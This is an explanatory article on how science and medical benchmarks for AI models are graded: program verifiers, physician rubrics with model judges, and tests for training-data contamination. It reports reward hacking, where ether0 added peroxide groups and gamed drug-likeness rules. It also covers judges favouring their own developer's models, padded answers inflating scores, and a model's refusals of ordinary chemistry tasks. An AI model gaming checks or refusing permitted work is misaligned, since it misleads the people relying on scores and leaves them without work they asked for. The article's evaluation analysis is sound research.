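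Even when answers are checked by computation, a model can be right by luck. If asked how many rings a molecule has, for example, it can guess "two" and often be correct. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,111 questions on 849 molecules, therefore pairs most counting questions with a question about which atoms are involved. It also varies how the SMILES strings are written. A model that can work out the structure should do equally well with CCO and OCC, which both represent ethanol. If its score falls on unusual spellings, it has probably learned familiar strings instead.

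In *MolLangBench*, Cai, Bai and colleagues show that models can answer a question about a molecule's structure correctly without locating the right atoms. Qwen3-Max gave the right basic answer on 48.6% of these questions but located the right atoms on only 18.6%. For GPT-5, the figures were 92.3% and 86.2%.

MolLangBench also tests whether a model can edit a molecule as instructed, or write one from a detailed written description. Each description took about an hour of expert time. One person wrote it, a second revised it, and two more tried to redraw the molecule from the description alone. The team kept the item only if both drew exactly the right molecule. Redrawing is a better check than reading the description and approving it, because an ambiguous phrase leads to a wrong drawing.

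Georgia Tech's *AI Falls Short on 'Simple' Chemistry Tasks, New Study Finds* highlights that GPT-5 wrote the right molecule for 43% of the descriptions. About 31% of its answers were not valid molecules, and the remaining 26% were valid but wrong. For Claude Opus 4.1, 92% of answers were valid but only 33% were right, so a score for valid SMILES alone would have put it well ahead of GPT-5.

Notation also made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 edited 78.5% of molecules correctly in SMILES but only 19.5% in SELFIES, an alternative text format. These tests therefore partly measure a model's practice with a notation.

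Newer models have nearly solved the writing task. For MolLangData, Cai and colleagues tested later models on the original 200 descriptions and an extended set of another 200. The table gives the share of exact matches for five OpenAI models.

| Model | Version date | Original set (%) | Extended set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 64.0 | 71.0 |
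| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 88.5 | 95.0 |

GPT-5 did slightly worse here than in the original test, possibly because of different settings. Across both sets, GPT-5.5 got 374 of 400 right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 367, a difference too small to rank them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four of the original 200 descriptions and got 181 of the other 196 right (92.35%). Counting the refusals as wrong would lower its score to 90.5%. A benchmark should report refusals separately, because a chemist would want to know whether a model failed at a task or refused to do it.

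Success at writing a molecule from its description does not extend to all of chemistry. *ChemInsight* (November 2026) reports consistently low scores on its own chemistry tests, even though eight of the models tested were among the latest reasoning models. It also criticises benchmarks that give a single score, because that score does not show which step a model gets wrong.

A verifier also makes a benchmark easy to train for, because the program that grades answers can also be used to reward correct ones during training. Cai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on their descriptions, and its score on the original MolLangBench set rose from 12.5% to 65%. Such gains may not carry over to other tasks. *CHEMSETS*, a 2025 comparison of chemistry models, found that specialised models did poorly outside the tasks they had trained on and that general reasoning models with public weights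 beat them.

### Prompts, formats and settings

A strict program may reject a correct answer because of its format, as in the early Medmarks trials, for instance when a molecule lacks the tags that a benchmark requires around it. *CHEMSETS* reports that scores are highly sensitive to prompts, answer formats and text-generation settings, partly because several benchmarks have their own tags. A model trained on those tags has an advantage unrelated to chemistry.

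Mirza and colleagues dealt with this with a program that looks for the letter or number in the requested place, converts words such as "one" to digits, and passes the reply to a language model if those steps fail. Builders should read a sample of the replies that earned no credit to separate answers the program couldn't read from wrong ones.

Reasoning settings can matter even more. On ml-jku's *ChemSets Leaderboard*, since replaced by one for MolecularIQ, the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 65.6% on ChemIQ with high reasoning effort and 36.9% with medium effort. This difference is larger than most of the gaps between models, so a score is hard to use without its settings.

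### When the verifier is itself a prediction

Counting atoms is exact, but many useful properties can only be measured or estimated. The ether0 benchmark includes both kinds of task. Narayanan and colleagues assembled 640,730 problems, most of them for training, and used different checks for different tasks:

- For a formula, a functional group or the product of a reaction, ordinary code checks the molecule.
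- For a change in solubility, a trained model predicts the solubility of the new molecule.
- For properties that no program predicts well, such as scent, the question is multiple choice with a key from laboratory measurements.

In retrosynthesis questions, the model is given a target molecule and must propose a reaction that makes it. An answer passes only if the starting materials are in a catalogue of purchasable compounds and a program called Molecular Transformer predicts that they react to give the target. On the benchmark's separate reaction questions, Molecular Transformer predicted only 64.1% of the products correctly. It may do better on the retrosynthesis targets, which the team generated from standard reaction patterns. Still, a program with that record will sometimes reject a good route or accept one that fails in the lab.

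Models also learn to exploit loose rules. In early versions, ether0 added peroxide groups (two oxygens bonded to each other) to its molecules just to reach the required number of oxygens. Narayanan and colleagues tried hand-written rules and scores for drug-likeness, but the model exploited these too. They settled on a stricter test, in which a program breaks the proposed molecule into its rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, and rejects it if any of these pieces is missing from a large collection of known molecules. This test also rejects sound molecules that contain a new type of ring.

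The team paid four chemists, three with doctorates and one doctoral candidate, to answer up to 200 questions each. They could draw molecules but could not search databases. ether0 beat them on the open questions. As with ChemBench, this result is weak evidence of how the same chemists would do with their usual software, and chemists rarely design molecules without it. General models also did poorly on the test, with GPT-OSS 120B scoring 18.9% on the *ChemSets Leaderboard*.

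### Primers and cloning plans

LABBench2 applies the same approach to DNA. Its sequence section, SeqQA2, has 20 task types with 20 questions each, and Laurent and colleagues wrote a verifier for each type.

One task is to design primers for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. Primers are short pieces of DNA that attach at either end of the stretch and mark where copying starts. Moving a primer a few letters along often works just as well, so many pairs are correct. The verifier simulates PCR to find where the model's two primers would attach and what they would copy.

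The cloning section, CloningQA, requires a complete plan. A task might be to insert the gene for a green fluorescent protein into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. The model has to choose the DNA pieces and enzymes and write out every step in a simple fixed language. A program then checks the components and runs the plan from start to finish. The multiple-choice questions in LAB-Bench covered only a narrow part of each cloning problem, so a model could answer correctly with a plan that would fail at another step.

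Laurent and colleagues put the sequence in the prompt, supplied it as a file, or had the model retrieve it from a database. Models generally did slightly better when the sequence was in the prompt, but for SeqQA2 a file was nearly as good. In the cloning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files when they also had tools. Models scored very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence. The retrieval score is therefore the relevant one for a laboratory that expects a model to start from a gene's name, since the model is given the sequence in the other two conditions.

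Long sequences probably explain the advantage of files in cloning, where the input often exceeds 3,000 letters. If a model copied each letter correctly 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, its chance of copying 3,000 letters without a mistake would be:

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

About one plan in four would contain a copying error, no matter how good the biology was. A model that can run code can use a program to extract the right piece from the file instead of retyping it. Tools, most likely code, raised scores substantially on both sections and narrowed the differences between models.

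CloningQA has only 14 tasks, so each is worth about 7 percentage points, and a difference of one or two tasks between the results with files and with pasted text means little. GPT-5.2 Pro scored artificially low with files because its interface did not accept the right file types.

The SeqQA2 average also combines very different scores. Models did worst at finding or changing a particular piece of a long sequence, as in primer design, and better at judging a whole sequence.

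Whether a benchmark should allow code depends on its intended use. Bartmann and colleagues point out that chemistry software solves their questions trivially, and they withhold tools to test whether a model understands structure. A biologist will normally give the model software, so the score with tools better indicates what the model can do in a laboratory.

### What a verifier leaves out

A verifier checks only the conditions that its author wrote down. In the ether0 retrosynthesis task, it checks that a supplier sells the ingredients and that a predictor outputs the right product. A route can pass with a yield of 2%, where almost none of the starting material becomes product. It can also pass with an ingredient that costs thousands of dollars a gram, or one that a careful chemist would avoid because a safer route exists.

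Checking for familiar rings and groups only partly tests ease of synthesis, because they can still combine into a molecule that would take months to make. Narayanan and colleagues noticed that ether0's accepted answers contained too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but which drug designers prefer to avoid. Late in training, they added a reward for avoiding nitro groups, but they did not count answers containing them as wrong.

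Unless a simulation checks for problems such as primers sticking to each other, it can also accept primers that match the right places but copy DNA poorly in a tube. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 does not cover bench work and that its results depend on how reliable the verifiers are.

Benchmark builders can partly measure what a grading program misses by giving a chemist or biologist 50 answers that the program accepted and asking which ones they would try. If the expert would reject 20, the builders can turn the most common reasons into new checks, such as a price limit or a list of ingredients to avoid. Some reasons can't be programmed as checks. For example, a cloning plan may produce exactly the requested plasmid but not be worth carrying out, because the laboratory next door already has that plasmid or because the experiment it is for could not answer the research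 question.

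## Grading long answers with rubrics and model judges

A program that can count the atoms in a molecule can't tell whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and safe. Physicians can judge this, but they don't have time to read thousands of replies from every new model. Benchmark builders therefore ask experts to write a rubric once for each question, listing weighted criteria for what a good answer contains and what it must avoid. A language model, known as a model judge, then marks every answer against the rubric.

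### From criteria to a score

Suppose the man with the dry cough asks a chatbot himself. He says that he has been coughing for six weeks, that he started lisinopril two months ago, and that he wants to know what to do. A physician might write these four criteria, which the judge applies to two answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that lisinopril may be causing the cough | +5 | Met | Met |
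| Advises him to ask his doctor about a different drug | +3 | Met | Met |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care, such as swollen lips | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Tells him to stop the tablets before speaking to his doctor | −6 | Not met | Met |

The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points:

Answer A: (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 80%

Answer B: (5 + 3 + 2 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40%

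An answer that only told him to stop the tablets would score −60%. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

If the last criterion read "tells him to stop lisinopril", it would penalise good advice, because a doctor who switches the man to losartan also stops the lisinopril. With a penalty of 3 points instead of 6, answer B would score 70%, not far behind answer A. Good advice can offset dangerous advice under this kind of scoring, so a hospital should ask how often a model met the harmful criteria as well as what its average score was.

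### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Warner and colleagues describe it as a set of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, for which 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 different criteria. The physicians' work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), which describes a cheaper way to produce rubrics. The model being tested reads a conversation and writes one reply to the last message.

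*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark of the same type, reports that a typical HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria and that the judge is a single OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. Language models generated most of the conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that others came from people trying to make a model fail.

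Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the same models scored 0.0%, 31.6% and 46.2%. GPT-4o's score of exactly zero over 1,000 conversations probably means that its penalties outweighed its points and OpenAI reported the negative average as zero.

Averages also hide bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) summarises HealthBench's results and notes that worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average. It singles out handling emergencies and asking for missing information as areas where models were unreliable.

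HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that compares medical benchmarks, tested eight models on HealthBench, from GPT-6 Astra down to much weaker ones such as Grok 4.3. Their scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points, so the project's index uses HealthBench's successor instead.

### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, has 525 cases in which a clinician consults a model. They cover patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics, and GPT-5.4 is the judge. The scoring also adjusts for answer length.

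*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports the launch scores. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. Physicians scored 43.7 despite having unlimited time and web access. They also worked on cases in their own specialty, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* (Fierce Healthcare).

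The physicians lost points for leaving out anything on the list, as well as for errors, and a doctor writing to a colleague leaves out a lot on purpose. Their score therefore does not mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. However, the choice of cases probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians', because about a third of the cases came from physicians looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI deliberately included extra hard ones.

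In November 2026, the *InclusionMed* team published its own run of the benchmark, in which each model answered each case eight times. The team broke down the results by skill for ten models, seven of which are shown in the table.

| Model | Clinical decisions | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
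| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 78.3 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 61.4 | 21.0 |

All ten models scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decisions. They differed most on safety and ethics, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 22 points below Claude Opus 5.5 despite nearly matching it on clinical decisions. Some categories are small. Patient communication has at most 32 cases, so a gap of a few points there means little.

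### LifeSciBench

OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* applies the same method to biology and drug discovery. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Just over half the tasks come with files such as gel images, DNA sequences or spreadsheets. The rubrics have 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task.

In one task, the model receives raw sequencing data for a plasmid and must identify the proteins the plasmid is designed to produce and propose how to change it. The rubric gives 12 points for reporting the encoded sequence with at least 99% accuracy and fewer points for naming each component and for suggesting particular changes, so a model that identifies half the components still earns some points.

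Each task went through at least two rounds of expert review. Reviewers checked the facts and made sure the rubric required only what the question asked for. Another 453 experts then rated the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work.

In each attempt, the model receives the task and its files, can search the web, and writes one answer with no follow-up. The attempt passes if the answer earns at least 70% of the points. Models attempt each task more than once, so each task also has its own pass rate.

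| Model | Average score (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 20.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9 | 13.0 |

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, had a pass rate of 45.1% on text-only tasks but 28.1% on those with files or links. On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points on average but passed on fewer than 20% of its attempts. Partial credit helps developers, but a biologist can't use a cloning plan with one wrong DNA end. The pass rate is therefore the better guide to whether an answer is usable, although the 70% pass mark is still low for a plan in which every step has to work. These models are no longer the newest, so the figures are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what the best models can do now.

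### How to test a judge

A model judge can misread an answer, so a builder has to measure how often it does, usually by having experts grade a sample of answers and comparing their marks with the judge's. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) graded open-ended tasks with a jury of three language models, whose ratings they averaged. They compared the jury's ratings with clinicians' ratings on 56 items, using the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

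The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can stand in for clinicians. But there were so few items that the 95% range for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. Much simpler programs, which compare an answer's text with a reference answer, did about as well. BERTScore, which compares meanings, reached 0.44 overall. On one of the two sets of items, plain word overlap reached 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the jury.

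The calculation also rescaled each rater's marks to the same average and spread, so a jury that gave every answer an extra point would have shown the same agreement. This doesn't matter for ranking models, but the result can't show whether a score of 80% is too generous.

The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43, which suggests that one doctor's ratings are a poor standard for evaluating the model judge. The builder should have at least two experts grade each answer independently and rewrite the criteria on which the experts disagree.

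Benchmark builders can also test the judge on cases where the correct verdict is known. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this for a study that compared exam questions with and without options and also asked models to reconstruct a question from its options. On the reconstruction task, the judge accepted 119 of 120 true paraphrases and rejected all 156 random mismatches. On answers to questions without options, it accepted all 3,892 that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one.

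These checks catch a broken judge, but they are easy because a random mismatch is usually about another subject. On 519 harder pairs, including short restatements and similar questions on different facts, the judge agreed with other AI raters 93.3% of the time. It accepted 84% of the pairs that the raters considered equivalent and rejected 96% of the others. The judge and the raters were all Claude models, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

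Error rates like these can be used to correct a score. If *m* is the share of answers the judge accepts, *a* the share of correct answers it accepts and *r* the share of wrong answers it rejects, the true share of correct answers is:

(*m* + *r* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *r* − 1)

With *m* = 0.509 (the models' average on open answers), *a* = 0.84 and *r* = 0.96, the result is 0.469 ÷ 0.80, or about 59%. This is only an illustration, because the error rates come from comparing questions rather than answers, but it shows that a judge that looks accurate can still shift a score by 8 points.

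The only human check on the answers themselves was the veterinarian's review of 50 verdicts. The veterinarian fully endorsed 49 of them, and the other was borderline because the model had answered "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in both strands. By the Wilson method, this result is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 90% to nearly 100%.

The most useful test answers are near misses. For the cough question, a builder could write one that recommends replacing lisinopril with ramipril. It meets the criterion "advises a different drug", but ramipril is in the same class and is likely to cause the same cough. If the judge awards the points, the builder should change the criterion to "a drug of a different class".

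### Long answers and long lists

Bedi and colleagues argue that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious answers. They were presenting a rival benchmark, but the scoring method supports their claim, because an extra sentence can earn points and loses them only if it meets a negative criterion.

One example task in *LifeSciBench* asks whether a mouse experiment is enough proof of concept for a new Alzheimer's drug. The rubric has eleven criteria worth a total of 72 points, and none of them deducts points. Concluding that the experiment is not enough earns only 5 points, while naming its limitations earns the other 67. A model could therefore list every limitation, wrongly conclude that the evidence is sufficient, and still score 93%, though few models would contradict themselves so plainly.

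Another task asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies for a patient with cervical cancer. The rubric gives 3 points for each of five possible targets, so a model that discusses only two, as the question suggests, earns 6 of those 15 points. Reviewers were supposed to catch rubric requirements that aren't in the question, but they missed this one.

HealthBench Professional's length adjustment is one remedy, and it seems to have a large effect. *InclusionMed* also reports the share of criteria that models satisfied before any adjustment. Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.7 were fairly close on medical accuracy, at 65.1% and 69.3%, and Qwen led on completeness, 74.7% to 66.3%. After the adjustment, Qwen scored 34.3 on treatment planning and Grok scored 52.2. The two measures also combine the criteria differently, so length may not explain the whole gap.

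Whether such an adjustment is fair depends on the reader. A doctor between appointments loses time to a long answer, while a patient who has just received a diagnosis may want the detail. Benchmark builders can measure how padding affects scores by adding a paragraph of true but unhelpful advice to 100 answers and grading them again. If the average score rises, the rubrics need penalties for irrelevant material or the task needs a word limit.

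### When a developer grades its own models

OpenAI built all three of these benchmarks, and its models came first on each when it published the results. At HealthBench Professional's launch, GPT-5.4 also graded its own answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite evidence that model judges can favour their own text or that of similar models. They chose a judge from Anthropic, which had no model in their test.

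The *InclusionMed* results are consistent with such a bias but don't prove it. On HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as judge, an OpenAI model scored highest in all six categories of medical skill. The ranking was very different on PhysicianBench, where models carry out tasks in a simulated patient-record system and programs do part of the grading by inspecting the records. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of those cases, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Gemini 4 Argon 59%, compared with 46% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But operating a record system and giving advice are different skills, and OpenAI's models may be better at advice.

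Some models may also have been trained more on what the rubrics reward. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes physicians reviewing more than 700,000 example answers and turning their feedback into evaluation criteria. *Health-SCORE* goes further and uses rubric scores as rewards in training. A model developed this way can score well on similar rubrics even when the judge is neutral.

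A builder needs judges from different developers to grade the same answers in order to isolate the judge's preference. Suppose an OpenAI judge puts the GPT answers 5 points ahead of the Claude answers, and an Anthropic judge puts them 1 point behind. The 6-point difference must come from the judges, because the answers are the same. Physicians who don't know which model wrote each answer can then grade the answers too, to show which judge is more accurate.

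Some safeguards exist. Outside physicians and scientists wrote the rubrics, and outsiders can run both HealthBench benchmarks themselves. The *InclusionMed* run is one such outside run, but it kept GPT-5.4 as the judge and so would reproduce any favouritism. Some *InclusionMed* collaborators work for Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the comparison.

OpenAI has also had a separate panel of physicians compare answers by models and by physicians. The panel reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians'. This supports the launch result that models can outscore doctors on such tasks, but it is not evidence about other developers' models.

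*LifeSciBench* is harder to check. The paper discloses OpenAI's interest and describes a comparison between expert and automated grades, but it doesn't give the results of that comparison or name the judge model. It also says that OpenAI may not release all the tasks. The half-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to trust until someone outside OpenAI regrades a sample.

### Whose medicine the criteria describe

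A rubric records what particular doctors think a good answer is. One general criterion in *Health-SCORE* gives credit for suggesting that the user consult a healthcare provider. That advice is sensible for a patient with chest pain, but of little use to a cardiologist or someone three days' travel from a clinic. Guidelines also differ between countries, and *ClinConsensus* points out that HealthBench does not use China's.

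HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, so one country's habits are less likely to dominate. But each rubric reflects the views of the few people who worked on it. Across the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, including HealthBench Professional, researchers could identify the country for only 338 of 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

Another option is to count only the criteria on which doctors agree. HealthBench Consensus does this with 34 criteria that several physicians validated, such as telling someone to seek emergency care when they need it. But models already meet most of them. GPT-4o, which scored 32.0% on the full benchmark, got 88.7% on this subset, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 95.7%. The harder criteria seem to be the ones that another doctor might have written differently.

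A hospital that wants to use such a benchmark can have two of its clinicians read a sample of the rubrics and mark every criterion that conflicts with local practice. If the hospital has kept the judge's verdict on each criterion, it can remove those criteria and recalculate every model's score without running the models again.

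## Checking whether the model has seen the questions

Careful grading can show that an answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it. MedQA's questions and answers have been public since 2020, and developers train language models on much of the public web, so a model may have been trained on the questions it is tested on. How much this matters depends on exactly what test material was in the training data and what the benchmark is for.

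### What a model may have met

Take the invented question about the man whose dry cough began after he started lisinopril. A model could have an advantage on it for any of these reasons:

- The training data included the question with its answer, for example in a copy of the benchmark on a site that hosts datasets.
- The training data included the question alone, perhaps because a student had asked about it on a forum and nobody had replied.
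- The training data included a textbook which explains that lisinopril can cause a cough and losartan rarely does.
- The training data included a commercial question bank with a near-copy, in which a 61-year-old woman coughs after starting ramipril.
- The model searches the web during the test and finds a page with the question and its answer.

A model can legitimately use facts it learned from a textbook to answer a licensing exam, because the exam tests whether candidates have learned such facts. In a retrieval task, however, a model that memorized during training how many patients in a trial stopped taking losartan can give the number without finding the paper, so its score no longer measures search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises this doubt about search agents (models that run their own web searches) in general, since they may only be verifying answers they memorized during training.

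Question banks are harder to classify. Medical students practise on them too, but a model that has read thousands of near-copies of exam questions may do much better on exam cases than on patients who don't resemble those cases.

### Searching for copies

A developer can search the training data for long runs of words from the benchmark. Outsiders rarely have that data, so they search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU this way, nine from each subject. They searched for the first 150 characters of each question and read the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, including five of the nine on anatomy and three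 of the nine on medical genetics.

The true share of questions online is probably higher. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker and found 45% of their MMLU sample on the web. They also measured how well search tools agreed with people's own searches. Tavily, the tool Reddy M and Karmakar used, had a kappa of only 0.20, compared with 0.44 for Google.

A copy of a question on the web shows that a model could have trained on it, but not that the model did or that it memorized the answer. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that Balepur and colleagues found online and 75% on the rest, but widely copied questions may be easier. Removing the online questions from all twelve benchmarks in their study did not change the ranking of the models. Reddy M and Karmakar also give an "estimated performance gain" of 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. They multiplied accuracy by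 the contaminated share and by a fixed 0.4, so the gain is assumed rather than measured.

Finding no copy of a question online doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen it, either. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that developers may train on private or purpose-made data that no search engine covers. The report's search was cheap, at about $900 in fees for six benchmarks.

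### Asking the model to finish or recognise a question

Another approach is to test the model's memory directly. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), Nori, King and colleagues showed GPT-4 part of a question and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. On SQuAD 2.0, a widely copied reading test, GPT-4 reproduced 17% of questions with 99% overlap. On official USMLE materials, it never reached 50% overlap. Those materials were behind a paywall, so the result doesn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the questions in MedQA.

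A close match is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text. A model trained on the cough question can fail to reproduce its wording but still have learned that the answer was losartan, so a poor match is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the question.

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test on twelve recent models with 180 medical exam questions. They gave each model the first half of each question to complete, once with the name of the benchmark and once without. The models produced near-verbatim endings in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it. These models evidently do not store many of the questions word for word.

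The Data Contamination Quiz tests whether a model can pick the original question from a list that also contains paraphrases, which is easier than reciting the question. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) applied the quiz to Polish specialist exams. The quiz estimates the contaminated share as a range, and the upper end is the best raw score, including lucky guesses. The estimate was about 11% for Qwen3.6-27B and 17% to 27% for one Polish model. Pokrywka and colleagues call the contamination negligible, but they advise some caution because the quiz normally names the benchmark and theirs had no established name. To save money, they tested only one model from each family, so they have no result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that beat the human examinees.

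Other detectors look for statistical traces in a model's output or in the probabilities it assigns to words. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested many of them, and in one setting five of them had average scores between 48 and 58, where guessing would score about 50. If such a detector finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has not seen the questions.

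### Changing the wording or writing new questions

If a model depends on familiar wording, its score should fall when the wording changes. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases (5.1 points lower), and 54.5% on versions that described things instead of naming them (7.0 points lower). The paper's breakdown by subject gives 66.0% for the originals, which would make the second drop 11.5 points, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

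Describing things instead of naming them also makes questions harder. If the cough question mentioned "a drug that blocks the enzyme that makes angiotensin II", the reader would first have to identify the drug. Reddy M and Karmakar report no expert check that the rewritten questions were as clear and as difficult as the originals. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, did better on them than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, barely above guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a fault in reading the model's answers seems more likely.

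In another test, the models had to fill in a wrong answer option or a missing word from the question. According to the paper, 72.5% of questions triggered "memorization signals". That figure is far too high to accept as a measure of memorization, because a missing word is often obvious from context, such as "cough" in "a dry ___ for six weeks, with clear lungs".

New questions avoid the rewording problem, since a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites an early report that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A gap that large is hard to explain without memorization, but smaller gaps are ambiguous. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues created two sets of questions from the same source material, one by having a language model write them and the other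 by blanking out words. Results on the two sets followed very different patterns over time, so lower scores on new questions can come from the way the questions were written.

To control for differences in difficulty, the experts who wrote the original questions should write the new ones to the same specification, and a group of people should answer both sets. If the people score 70% on both and the model drops from 95% to 88%, contamination is a good explanation. If the people's score also drops by 7 points, the new questions are probably just harder.

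The most direct experiment is to add test questions to a model's training data deliberately. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, training models of several sizes on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of a mathematics benchmark. A hospital judging a finished product cannot use this method because it requires training the model.

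### Rebuilding a question from its options

The reconstruction test by Nananukul and Kejriwal works on any model because it needs only the model's text output. Each model received the answer options and a hint about the type of exam, then wrote a question. A model judge accepted the question if it tested the same knowledge as the original. Across 2,576 questions, Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3%.

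The models also did better on the questions they could rebuild. With the options shown, they averaged 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the options, they averaged 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points.

However, a model may be able to rebuild a question it has never seen, because the options can reveal the topic, as they do in the cough question. When two AI raters inspected 120 accepted attempts, both judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither found an attempt that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, although the instructions had discouraged such details. A useful control would run the same test on newly written questions. If models rebuilt a quarter of those as well, the test would be measuring inference rather than memory.

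### How much the score could be inflated

To estimate the effect, suppose that the model has seen the questions it can rebuild and none of the others. If *f* is the share it has seen, then:

score = *f* × accuracy on seen + (1 − *f*) × accuracy on unseen

Suppose also that without the leak it would have done equally well on both groups. Its score would then equal its accuracy on unseen questions, and the difference is:

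inflation = *f* × (accuracy on seen − accuracy on unseen)

With *f* = 0.25, this gives 0.25 × 7.4 = 1.9 points with the options and 0.25 × 14.5 = 3.6 points without them. These estimates combine the best models' share with the average gap for all twelve models, whereas the table uses each model's own figures.

| Model | Share rebuilt (%) | Gap with options (points) | Inflation (points) | Gap without options (points) | Inflation (points) |
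|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5 | 11.6 | 1.8 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 12.9 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 1.3 |

These estimates could be too high, because easy questions may be easier both to answer and to rebuild. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing different models on the same question. Models that had rebuilt the question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference). This suggests that most of the gap comes from differences between questions and that the real inflation could be close to zero.

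But the estimates could also be too low, since a model may have seen a question that it fails to rebuild. Suppose a model had seen every question it rebuilt and half of the others, so that *f* was 0.625. Half of the "unseen" group would then have been seen, and the measured gap of 7.4 points would be only half the true gap of 14.8. The inflation would be 0.625 × 14.8, or about 9 points. Comparing models on the same question wouldn't reveal this if they had all trained on the same copy of the benchmark. The estimate of 2 to 4 points is therefore an upper limit only if the model hadn't seen the questions it failed to rebuild. Testing the model on fresh questions of equal difficulty would resolve this better than further analysis of the old ones.
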